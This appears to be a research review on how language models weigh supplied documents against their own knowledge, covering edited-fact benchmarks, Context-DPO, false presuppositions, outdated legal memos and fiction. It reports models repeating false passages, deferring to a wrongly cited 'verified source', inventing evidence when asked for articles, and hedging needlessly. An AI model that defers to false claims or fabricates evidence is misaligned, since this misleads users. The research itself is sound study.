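Bi, Liu and colleagues measured truthfulness with *TruthfulQA*'s multiple-choice questions, and obedience with MQuAKE, a set of questions that depend on several linked facts. In MQuAKE, the prompt contains "edits" that replace some of these facts. One question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the creator of the wrestling program *WWE Velocity* is a citizen. The edits make Stan Lee the creator and German the official language of the United States. Lee's wife was a U.S. citizen, so the expected answer is German. The prompt also includes worked examples of how to apply edits, so the edits are suppositions, not mistakes by the user.

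The table gives results for the model with seven billion parameters. The two columns after *TruthfulQA* show its accuracy on edited facts after ten worked examples, first without step-by-step reasoning and then with it. The last column shows its results with MeLLo, a procedure that splits each question into simpler ones and checks each answer against the edits.

| Method | *TruthfulQA* (MC1) | Edited facts | Edited facts, with reasoning | Edited facts, with MeLLo |
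|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 54.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 39.4% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 67.5% | 65.7% | 31.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 64.9% | 60.5% | 29.8% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 32.7% | 26.5% | 22.6% |

TruthX improved truthfulness the most but also did by far the most damage to the model's use of edited facts, cutting accuracy with reasoning from 82.5% to 26.5%. The raw figures are more reliable than the paper's stated declines, which mix percentage points with relative changes and variously give the largest drop as 60.3%, 67.9% or 69.7%. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on edited facts with reasoning fell from 86.3% to between 64.9% and 70.3%, depending on the method.

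DoLa and ITI don't clearly fit a simple trade-off, because they reduced the use of edits without improving this truthfulness score. DoLa did improve another score based on the same questions, from 54.6 to 60.8. The methods possibly reduced the use of edits because they disrupt the model in general. Bi, Liu and colleagues count an answer as unfaithful if it ignores an edit, denies it or departs from the format of the worked examples, and disruption could cause the format errors.

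The token probabilities are better evidence that the methods push models back toward memory. For 2,000 questions, Bi, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the first tokens that differ between the prompt's answer and the remembered one, such as "States" and "Kingdom" in "United States" and "United Kingdom". The unmodified models usually gave the token from the prompt's answer a probability above 0.8. Every method lowered the average probability of that token and raised that of the remembered one. With TruthX, the remembered token became the more likely of the two. Context-aware decoding, which subtracts the predictions the model makes without the document, pushes models toward the document instead.

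Step-by-step reasoning slightly helped the unmodified model but lowered accuracy with all four methods, perhaps because each extra step was another chance for the real creator of *WWE Velocity* to appear. In one failure, the model started from the false premise that Stan Lee was the creator, worked through his wife's citizenship, and then wrote that the language of the United States is not German but primarily English. MQuAKE counts this answer as wrong, although the correction would be right under factual grading.

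### Rewarding answers from invented passages

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to follow a passage even when it is false. They took about 30,000 facts from Wikidata about well-known people and things, had GPT-4 write passages stating some of them, and then replaced names in the passages with others of the same type. They started with true passages because a model asked to describe a false fact might ignore or contradict it. Their dataset, ConFiQA, has 6,000 questions with one false fact each, 6,000 that need several linked facts of which one is false, and 6,000 in which all the linked facts are false.

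In one example, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American in the altered passage, and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, leads the United States. The model has to name the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer in the training pair contains reasoning from the passage to Komšić, and the rejected one contains reasoning from the real facts to Charles III. Bi, Huang and colleagues call the preferred answer "faithful" and the rejected one "stubborn". A developer training against factual errors would reverse the preference.

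They trained four small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer and its score on *TruthfulQA*.

| Model | One false fact, before → after | All facts false, before → after | *TruthfulQA* (MC1), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 38.8% → 52.7% | 32.9% → 31.7% |
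| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 21.7% → 48.9% | 40.8% → 41.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 14.1% → 46.7% | 54.7% → 52.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 10.0% → 54.9% | 42.8% → 43.0% |

Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had almost no effect, raising Qwen2-7B's score on single false facts from 24.0% to 24.8%. The contrast with the stubborn answer therefore seems to have been necessary.

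Bi, Huang and colleagues conclude that this training improved faithfulness without harming factual accuracy, and they recommend it as standard practice. Their evidence supports a narrower claim. The *TruthfulQA* questions came without a passage, so the results show that the models kept their knowledge, but not whether they would use it when a document is wrong. The ConFiQA results suggest that they would use it less. After training, when a passage contained a single false fact, Llama-2-7B repeated it 92.3% of the time. This is desirable in a reading exercise but dangerous for someone searching for medical advice. The training prompts contain only a passage and a question, and don't indicate that the passage is an exercise.

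The measure also penalizes some useful answers. An answer counts as faithful only if it gives the passage's answer without rejecting it or mentioning the real one, so "The passage says Komšić, but the real answer is Charles III" fails, even though it tells the user which answer is in the passage and which is true.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests models on about 4,900 problems, some with passages that contradict common sense. According to Bang and colleagues, the scoring program accepts any response that includes the expected answer, so a response that gave the passage's answer and then corrected it should pass. They also note that the test is demanding because developers usually train models to be accurate about the world.

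More capable models often did worse on these passages. In results collected in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5%, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 55.2%. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models tested, had the lowest score, 41.2%. The paper suggests that larger models rely more on their memory. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%, close to the top, so a capable model can still do well. On ConFiQA's single false facts, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer only 12.1% of the time, less often than any of the small models.

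Whether a low score is a fault depends on why the user supplied the passage. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes *FaithEval*, treats following the passage as correct even if the passage is flawed. *RECALL* (2023), a benchmark that adds false information to the text a model receives, instead rewards the model for giving the true answer. *Thomson* (2026), which relates its tests to legal practice, uses only the parts of *FaithEval* in which the passage lacks the answer or two documents disagree. In those cases a lawyer would want the model to report the problem, so the definitions conflict much less. *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, by Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, has models compare treatments using altered evidence from clinical trials, where an answer faithful to the evidence could be unsafe for a patient.

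### Correcting a false belief

Questions often contain beliefs that the user does not state. "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" falsely presupposes that he failed. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, sampled 100 real questions to chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13 of them. Benchmarks for this problem contain a much larger share of such questions, and some contain no other kind, so a model can score well on them by objecting to every question.

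Wang and colleagues compared several methods for catching false presuppositions on four benchmarks that also include ordinary questions. Methods that corrected more false premises almost always rejected more true ones too. Many of these methods list a question's premises and then check each one, and the checking was the weak step. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simple questions built from Wikidata, it rejected 94% of the false ones and accepted 76% of the true ones.

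Suppose 100 questions each rest on one premise, and 13 of these premises are false. At the accuracy measured on the cancer questions, the checker would catch about 12 of the false premises and wrongly dispute about 60 true ones. At the accuracy measured on the Wikidata questions, it would still wrongly dispute about 21 true premises.

To weigh the two kinds of question, Wang and colleagues gave each response a score from 1 to 5 and combined the averages:

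*overall score = 0.13 × score on false-premise questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions*

By this measure, the best method was to ask the model the question without mentioning presuppositions, even though the model then seldom corrected false ones. The formula treats a point lost on either kind of question as equally harmful. For cancer patients, accepting a dangerous myth could be much worse than an unnecessary correction, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may also be more common in medicine. Even so, a developer who trained a model only on false-premise questions would reward it for habitually disagreeing.

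How strongly a user presupposes a false claim also affects whether a model challenges it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average across the five levels, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level. Reasoning helped only a little. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false claims from 68.6% to 73.7%.

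The requests for articles are harder to judge than the questions, because a person who wants an article arguing for a false claim may believe it or may be preparing for a debate. Inventing evidence is a fault in either case, since it misleads the user about what evidence exists. Sathyanathan and colleagues found outright invention in about 12% of the 240 failures they read, nearly always in response to the requests for articles.

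In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how much an ordinary task can suppress corrections. They presented 300 false premises to eight models, first alone and then inside a request that included background, a required output and an instruction discouraging extra comments. The table shows how often four of the models corrected the premise.

| Model | Premise alone | Premise inside a task |
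|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The models clearly had the knowledge to correct most of these premises. The right-hand column may overstate how often a single request goes wrong, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise. But failures came after a median of only one to four attempts, depending on the model. The instruction against extra comments also creates a conflict between definitions, because a model that does what the user asked repeats a falsehood, and it can correct the premise only by disobeying. Most users who hold a false belief would probably not mind the correction.

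Chen, Lin and colleagues then steered Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity toward the pattern it shows when it corrects people. On 134 requests where the model had accepted a false premise, it corrected 58.2% with steering, compared with 20.5% when they told it to check the facts. But its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. With another method, which amplifies the part of the prompt that contains the false claim, the model corrected 32.8% and its test score did not fall. All 134 requests contained a false premise, so these results cannot show whether the changed model would also dispute true ones.

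Models may also respond differently to a false claim depending on who makes it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". This reversed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the exception. Most models followed the same wrong answer less often when it was endorsed by a user who claimed to be an expert. These newer models seem to give up their own answers much more readily than GPT-4o did on ConFiQA, perhaps because the note states the wrong answer directly and presents it as verified.

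Kumar and Chopra also removed parts of Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity associated with each kind of endorsement. Removing the "source" part reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the "user" part reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. A developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with mistaken users therefore cannot assume that it will also resist mistaken documents.

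### Training on both kinds of data

Suppose a developer combines pairs like those in ConFiQA, which prefer the answer in the passage, with pairs that prefer the true answer despite a false passage, as *RECALL* would. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes them, the two sets give opposite instructions for the same situation. DPO's loss function shows what happens. Let *a* be the answer that accepts the premise and *b* the one that corrects it. Training can change the odds of *a* against *b*, and *D* is the natural logarithm of that change:

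*D = ln (new odds of a against b / original odds of a against b)*

A pair that prefers *a* contributes a loss of −ln σ(β*D*), and a pair that prefers *b* contributes −ln σ(−β*D*). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training resists drifting from the original model. If a share *q* of the pairs prefer *a*, the average loss is:

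*−q ln σ(βD) − (1 − q) ln σ(−βD)*

This is lowest when σ(β*D*) = *q*, which means that the odds of *a* against *b* change by a factor of:

*(q / (1 − q))^(1/β)*

With equal numbers of each kind, the factor is 1, and training doesn't change the model's odds of accepting the premise. With β = 0.1, a common setting, and 60% of the pairs favoring acceptance, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If 60% favor correction instead, the odds fall by the same factor. Real training usually stops before this point, and no two prompts are exactly alike, but the calculation shows why mixed data need not produce a sensible compromise. A modest majority of the pairs can determine how the model treats every false premise, including those from users the majority does not represent.

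Marking the difference in the prompt removes the conflict. If every exercise passage comes with the words "Answer from this invented passage", and every question from a possibly mistaken user comes without them, the model can learn to favor *a* in the first case and *b* in the second. Yamin and colleagues found some support for this in small models. When they mixed suppositions into the original training instead of adding them later, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three kinds of question. The models learned faster when a special marker preceded each supposition, but they also succeeded without it, probably because a stated supposition already looked different from a plain fact in this artificial language.

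"Suppose" and "according to the passage" are good markers, but many users leave them out, and a model can learn to rely on the wrong cue. Results from Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest that some models treat a routine writing task as a sign to accept whatever it contains. When the prompt leaves the user's purpose unclear, a model can answer both possible requests, as in "Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, but your passage gives Freedstadt." Neither answer in ConFiQA's training pairs does this, and such a reply would count as a failure under its measure, so a developer who wants such replies has to change both the pairs and the measure.

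## Outdated and mistaken source documents

Someone who offers a document as evidence usually believes it, but it may be outdated or may never have been right. A teacher who invents a passage for an exercise, by contrast, knows it is false.

Suppose a lawyer has a 2023 memo stating that U.S. courts must defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The memo was correct when written, under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision. In 2024, the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so courts no longer have to defer. In 2026, the lawyer gives the memo to a model with one of three requests. The table shows which answer each definition favors. "Both" stands for "The memo says courts must defer, but the Supreme Court overruled that in 2024."

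| Definition | "Summarize this memo." | "Use this memo to tell me whether courts must defer to agencies." | "I'm challenging an agency's rule next month. Must the court defer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-unfaithfulness | "They must" | "They must" | "They must" |
| Factual error | "They must", read as "the memo says they must" | "They need not", or both | "They need not", or both |
| Unsupported confidence (the model knows of the 2024 ruling) | "They must", read the same way | "They need not", or both | "They need not", or both |
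| Unsupported confidence (training ended before the ruling) | "They must", read the same way | "As of 2023, they had to" | "As of 2023, they had to" |
| Intent failure | "They must" | "They must", or both | "They need not", or both |

Under the context-unfaithfulness definition, the same answer is best every time because answers are checked only against the memo. That answer works for the summary but could ruin the lawyer's case. A model with no information about the 2024 ruling cannot give the current rule, whichever definition is used to train it, but it can give the date of the rule it learned.

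Suppose the memo also dates *Chevron* to 1994. The memo's rule about deference was still the law in 2023, but the date was never correct. Checking the memo's age could therefore reveal that the rule is outdated, but not that the date is wrong.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

The memo might instead date from 2025 and report the end of deference, while the model's training ended in 2023. The document is then right and the model's memory is outdated. In both cases the model has two incompatible answers and cannot determine from the disagreement alone which is right. Rewarding the model for following documents therefore trains the wrong behavior in the first case, as does rewarding it for resisting them in the second.

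A model can also give an outdated answer when it has learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that four open-weight models sometimes preferred an outdated answer even though the researchers could elicit the current one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the current answer in 61% to 81% of these cases.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a document. For fifty questions, the document is recent and has a 95% chance of being right, while the model's memory has a 60% chance. For the other fifty, the document is old and has a 50% chance, while the model's memory has a 90% chance.

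| Rule | Errors with recent documents | Errors with old documents | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Always follow memory | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Follow the more reliable source for each kind | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |

The last rule requires the model to tell recent documents from old ones. When the model misclassifies a document, it follows the less reliable source, which is wrong 45% of the time on average. If it classifies 80% of the documents correctly, its error rate is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 45% = 15%. This rule beats both fixed rules if the model classifies more than about 53% of the documents correctly.

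Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give a general version of this argument. Let *π* be the share of documents that are right, *S*(1) a fixed rule's average score when the document is right, and *S*(0) its average score when the document is wrong. Then:

*S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)*

The score of every fixed rule, plotted against *π*, is a straight line. Someone who knows *π* can choose the best rule for that value, so the best attainable score is never below any of these lines. The formula assumes that only the share of right documents changes, not how hard each kind is to recognize.

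They tested this on a benchmark called GRACE, which is unrelated to the training method of the same name. It repeats each question with right, missing, wrong or conflicting facts from Wikidata, so only the context changes. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. A method that scored 70 and −65 would score below zero overall if fewer than about 48% of its documents were right.

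### How often models follow a wrong document

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They paired each question with a document and altered the answer in it by varying amounts. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both now obsolete, followed the document about 90% of the time when only the document was right. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time.

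Models were more likely to reject wildly wrong values. For one use of the drug olanzapine, the maximum daily dose is 30 mg. GPT-4o repeated the document's value when it was 45 mg, but when it was 300 mg, GPT-4o gave its original answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong. Outdated documents are probably harder to reject than such exaggerated errors, because their claims were once true.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real changes, found by comparing successive versions of Wikipedia. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, 10,000 of which were used in the tests. Every prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prioritize the latest information. The table compares prompts that each had three passages, always including one with the current answer. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

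| Model | Right / wrong, with two irrelevant passages | Right / wrong, with one irrelevant and one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% / 4.3% | 81.1% / 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% / 4.9% | 66.9% / 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% / 4.1% | 54.5% / 19.9% |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one at least tripled the share of wrong answers. Reordering the passages did not reliably help. Given only the current and outdated passages, Llama-3.1-70B was right 90.1% of the time when the current one came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the current passage last, when it was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% when that passage came first.

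A search engine that favors newer pages can remove some outdated material, but it also loses some current material. In the *HoH* search engine, this preference reduced the chance of an outdated article appearing in the top five results from 88% to 50%, and the chance of a current article appearing there from 87% to 70%.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied a model that can already give the current answer. They collected 317 official reversals in medicine, law (including *Loper Bright*), software and online platform policies. They counted an answer as "poisoned" if the model was right without a document but wrong when given an outdated one.

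With a neutral prompt, outdated medical guidance turned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's into wrong ones. Telling the models to follow the document in any conflict raised these rates to 75% and 66%. A model that obeys this instruction is doing what the user asked, so the neutral prompt is a fairer test of its judgment, although it was used on only about 50 questions per model. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document reversed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

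The same study shows why distrusting documents would lead to more errors. The models followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials. Without a document, even Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 87% of the time on recent medical reversals, and GPT-4o only 76%.

For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the user supposedly asked. This changed the models' answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A document collection that recorded "valid until June 2024" for the lawyer's memo would therefore be much more useful than one that recorded only "written in 2023".

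### Judging the document before using it

Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024), in *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, tried to remove falsehoods from the supplied text before the model could use them. They trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether each part of the text was true. The method averages the predictions of the five best classifiers and hides from the model any part whose average falls below a threshold.

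They tested Llama 2-Chat, now obsolete, on *TruthfulQA* questions, each paired with one true or false statement. When the model could answer a question on its own, it kept the right answer despite a false statement 85.8% of the time with the method, up from 13.7%. But when it had got the question wrong, a true statement corrected it 43.4% of the time, down from 76.3%.

Overall accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.5%, but hiding every statement would have raised it to 56.8%, so ignoring the context would have produced more than half of the gain. In a second test, where four in five statements were true, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 81.3%. The classifiers also depend on what the model has already learned, so they may well hide a correct report of a court ruling issued after the model was trained.

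Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal situated faithfulness, meaning that a model answers correctly whether or not the supplied context is correct. They measure it by averaging accuracy with true contexts and accuracy with false ones. A false document can't teach a model the right answer, so the highest possible score is:

*(1 + accuracy without any context) / 2*

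GPT-4o was right 70.8% of the time without context, which sets its ceiling at 85.4%. It scored 53.9% when told only to use the context, and about 78% when warned that the context might be wrong and left to weigh it against its own knowledge.

Huang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on preference pairs. They produced the preferred response by telling the model which source was right and having it explain why, and the rejected response by telling it the opposite. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes fast-changing facts, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 29.3% with false contexts and fell from 91.3% to 70.0% with true ones, compared with the model that simply used the context.

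This is a small improvement in situated faithfulness, which weights true and false contexts equally. But on these figures, the trained model is more accurate than the model that simply used the context only if fewer than about 56% of the documents are right. If 90% are right, the trained model would answer about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the other model.

A model's confidence can also be used to choose between its own answer and the document's. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-4o gave its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the difference in scale, and kept the more confident answer. Their results imply that GPT-4o then wrongly followed the document in about 21% of the cases where only its own answer was right, down from 61%, and wrongly kept its own answer in about 17% of the cases where only the document was right, up from 4%.

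The size of the disagreement between a model and its context is a poor guide to which one to trust. AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, pushes the model harder toward the context the more the context changes its predictions. Pham and Tran found that, with wrong contexts, this push was about equally strong whether Llama-3.1-8B's own answer was right or wrong. On 267 questions that the model could answer without help, a wrong context led to a wrong answer 19.9% of the time with ordinary decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. With correct contexts, AdaCAD scored highest of the methods they tested.

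Their own method has the model write short notes from its own knowledge, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. The model then answers using both the notes and the context. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer on its own, the notes raised its accuracy from 8.2% to 67.0% when the context was wrong.

A final step estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right and gives the best one only if that probability is above 50%. The developer can adjust these estimates by stating what share of documents, *π*, is usually right. If the system was trained with a share of *π₀*, the odds of any answer that comes from the document become:

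*new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]*

Pham and Tran trained with *π₀* = 0.25. Suppose the system gives the memo's answer a 40% chance of being right. If the developer expects 75% of the documents to be right, the odds increase ninefold, raising the chance to 86%. If the developer expects 10% to be right, the chance falls to 18%.

When *π* was set to the true share of correct contexts and that share was 50% or less, the system beat the best fixed method on GRACE by 21 to 26 points with the Qwen model. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%.

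The method did less well on other data. On *ClashEval* passages, its confidence estimates with Llama-3.1-8B were far too high, averaging 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, which the models had learned little about, it scored 2.0 with the Qwen model, compared with 11.4 for reading the document alone. The lawyer's model would likewise gain nothing from using its memory if it had never been trained on text about *Loper Bright*.

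### Reporting the conflict

The usual compromise is to report what the document says and point out the conflict, as in "The memo says they must, but the Supreme Court overruled that in 2024." This answer serves a lawyer who wanted either the memo's content or the current law, and it lets the lawyer check the ruling. Models seldom answer this way unprompted. Pham and Tran cite a 2024 study by Yike Wang and colleagues, which found that models rarely give a separate answer for each source.

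But not every disagreement needs a warning. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled the search results for 458 questions by the kind of disagreement they contained. The paper specifies what kind of answer each kind of disagreement calls for, and the table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning, gave that kind of answer.

| Search results | Appropriate answer | Questions | Ordinary prompt | Prompt names the kind of conflict |
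|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Answer directly | 161 | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Give different but compatible answers | Combine them without presenting a debate | 115 | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Contain conflicting opinions or research findings | Summarize the different views neutrally | 115 | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Include outdated or false information | Give the current, correct answer | 67 | 74.2% | 80.3% |

When some search results are outdated, Cattan and colleagues allow the answer to mention the older figures but don't require it. When a result is false, they want the model to disregard it. That makes sense when the user has never seen the results, but the lawyer has read the memo and may rely on it, so silently ignoring its error would be less helpful.

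In a sample of its failures, the model also often hedged needlessly, expressing uncertainty or listing several possible answers when the search results agreed or when some were just out of date. Rewarding every mention of a conflict would make this worse. Naming the kind of conflict in the prompt helped a great deal, but even the best model identified the kind correctly only 65.3% of the time.

A conflict report can also be false. Given the 2025 memo, a model trained before the ruling might write "The memo says courts need not defer, but the Supreme Court requires it." The lawyer would then have a confident but false correction to an accurate memo. The model's response should instead state that the memo describes a change missing from its training data, and give the cutoff date for that data.

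### How detectors and datasets treat the correction

Detectors that compare an answer only with the supplied text penalize true corrections of that text. *GSAR* (2026) describes two widely used examples. Vectara's HHEM compares a text with a source and labels the whole text as hallucinated or not. The RAGAS faithfulness score is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. If the lawyer's answer contains the claims "the memo says courts must defer" and "the Supreme Court overruled that in 2024", the memo supports only the first, so the answer scores 0.5. Without the correction, the answer would score 1. MiniCheck would also reject the correction.

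These detectors also accept claims that repeat a document's mistakes. In an example from *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a document gives the boiling point of water as 100°C at every altitude, so such a detector accepts 100°C as the boiling point at the summit of Everest.

An answer can be grounded in its sources and still use them badly. In tests by Cattan and colleagues, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences in the Gemini model's answers, but only 68.3% of the answers handled disagreement between sources appropriately. One answer gave both the correct release date for a season of *Prison Break* and a wrong one, each with a citation to a page that stated it. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the error.

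Separating contradictions from additions in a dataset solves only part of the problem. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) describes labels for "evident conflict" and "baseless information". The sentence about the 2024 ruling would count as baseless, because the memo could not have mentioned the ruling. "Courts need not defer" would count as a conflict. The labeling instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) state that a reference does not contradict a claim merely by omitting it. If the memo were the reference, the sentence about the ruling would therefore not count as a contradiction, but the conclusion that follows from it still would.

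To avoid penalizing the correction, annotators need to check each claim against the source it is about, and record the date of the question.

| Claim | Check against | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The memo says courts must defer" | The memo | Supported |
| "The Supreme Court overruled that in 2024" | The law when the user asks | True, from outside the memo |
| "Courts need not defer" | The law when the user asks | True, and corrects the memo |
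| "The Supreme Court still requires courts to defer" (in reply to the 2025 memo) | The law when the user asks | False correction |

The dataset should also record whether the user allowed outside information. If the lawyer asks for a summary containing only what is in the memo, the correction breaks that instruction, even though it is true. With these labels, a developer can build preference pairs that favor true corrections of outdated documents and reject false corrections of current ones.

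## Fiction and role-play

Suppose a user asks for a story about a lighthouse, and the model writes, "Mara, the keeper, found a letter from her dead brother." No such keeper or letter exists, but the model has not made a factual error, because it has not claimed that any of this happened. The lawyer's memo, by contrast, was meant for readers to rely on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's first attempt at a definition describes fiction as writing that misrepresents the world, but not in order to deceive. The first part is too simple, since a historical novel contains many true sentences. The second part explains why Mara's letter is not an error. A detector that checks claims against Wikipedia does not account for the writer's purpose, so it would mark every claim about Mara as unsupported.

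### Truth in a story

Claims about a story can be right or wrong. "Elizabeth Bennet marries Mr Darcy" is correct about Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, although neither person existed. In *Truth in fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis treats such a claim as if it began with "in such-and-such fiction", words that speakers often leave out.

Lewis explains when a claim is true in a story by using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The method has three steps:

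1. Take the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, not as fiction.
2. Keep those that differ least from our own world.
3. If the claim is true in all of these, it is true in the story.

A claim that is false in all the remaining worlds is false in the story. If it is true in some and false in others, the story leaves it open. The first step reflects how people tell stories. Lewis (1983) observes in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that a storyteller normally purports to tell the truth about things they know.

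The second step lets readers import facts from the real world. Austen never mentions Elizabeth's kidneys, but a world in which she has two is more like ours than one in which she has none. Lewis also offers a version that replaces our world with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. If a medieval romance never mentions astronomy, the Earth goes around the sun in that story on the first version, but the sun goes around the Earth on the second, because the people who first told the story believed that.

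The three outcomes match the labels true, false and unknown in Liu and colleagues' definition. The story becomes the reference, and the conflict policy is that the story overrides the real world only where the two differ. The table applies this to three kinds of story.

| Story | True in the story | False in the story | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | Elizabeth marries Mr Darcy | Elizabeth marries Mr Collins | What Elizabeth ate on her tenth birthday |
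| A new story that so far contains only the sentence about Mara | Mara had a brother | Mara was an only child | What the letter says |
| A novel about the Battle of Waterloo with an invented surgeon, Thomas Hale | Napoleon lost, unless the novel changes this | Hale spent the day of the battle in London | Where Hale learned surgery, if the novel never mentions it |

An established story has a fixed text, so annotators can label claims about it, such as what Sherlock Holmes's address is, much as they label claims about a news article. They also have to accept claims that the text doesn't state but any reader would assume.

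In a new story, the model's text establishes what is true. If the story mentions a letter, for example, the model's first description of it can't be wrong. Later text can contradict that description, which is usually a mistake, although some stories deliberately use a narrator who lies or misremembers.

A historical novel is harder because its author wants to keep some facts and change others. A commenter on the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, imagines writing one. The commenter might want the model to warn that a soldier cannot reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke of Wellington was at the other end of the field then. Another novelist might want the opposite. No rule for the whole genre can settle this, so the model needs to know which facts the user wants to keep.

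### Speaking sincerely and speaking in a role

Different standards apply when a model tells a story and when it answers a question in its own voice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses the document in training.

Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a speaker's own claim that something is true. An assertion is performative when both parties know that it does not directly express the speaker's own views. Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude is not being dishonest when it writes a persuasive essay for a view it does not hold, plays a villain, or tells a lie that the user has asked for.

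When Claude speaks sincerely, Anthropic wants it to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This is stricter than defining hallucination as unsupported confidence, which penalizes only overclaiming.

Some answers fall between a story and a sincere claim. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain its meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice. If the user asks directly whether tarot works, Claude should answer sincerely.

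Role-play has limits too. A company that builds a product on Claude can give it another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp". Claude may decline to confirm which model Aria runs on, but it must not deny being Claude or claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. A user who thinks Aria is a person does not know that its words are part of a role.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. These all concern the model itself, so the natural reading is that a pirate character can boast about treasure that does not exist. The new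 version also explains how the model should use earlier conversation and other context to work out what people intend, which should help it recognize when a user is role-playing.

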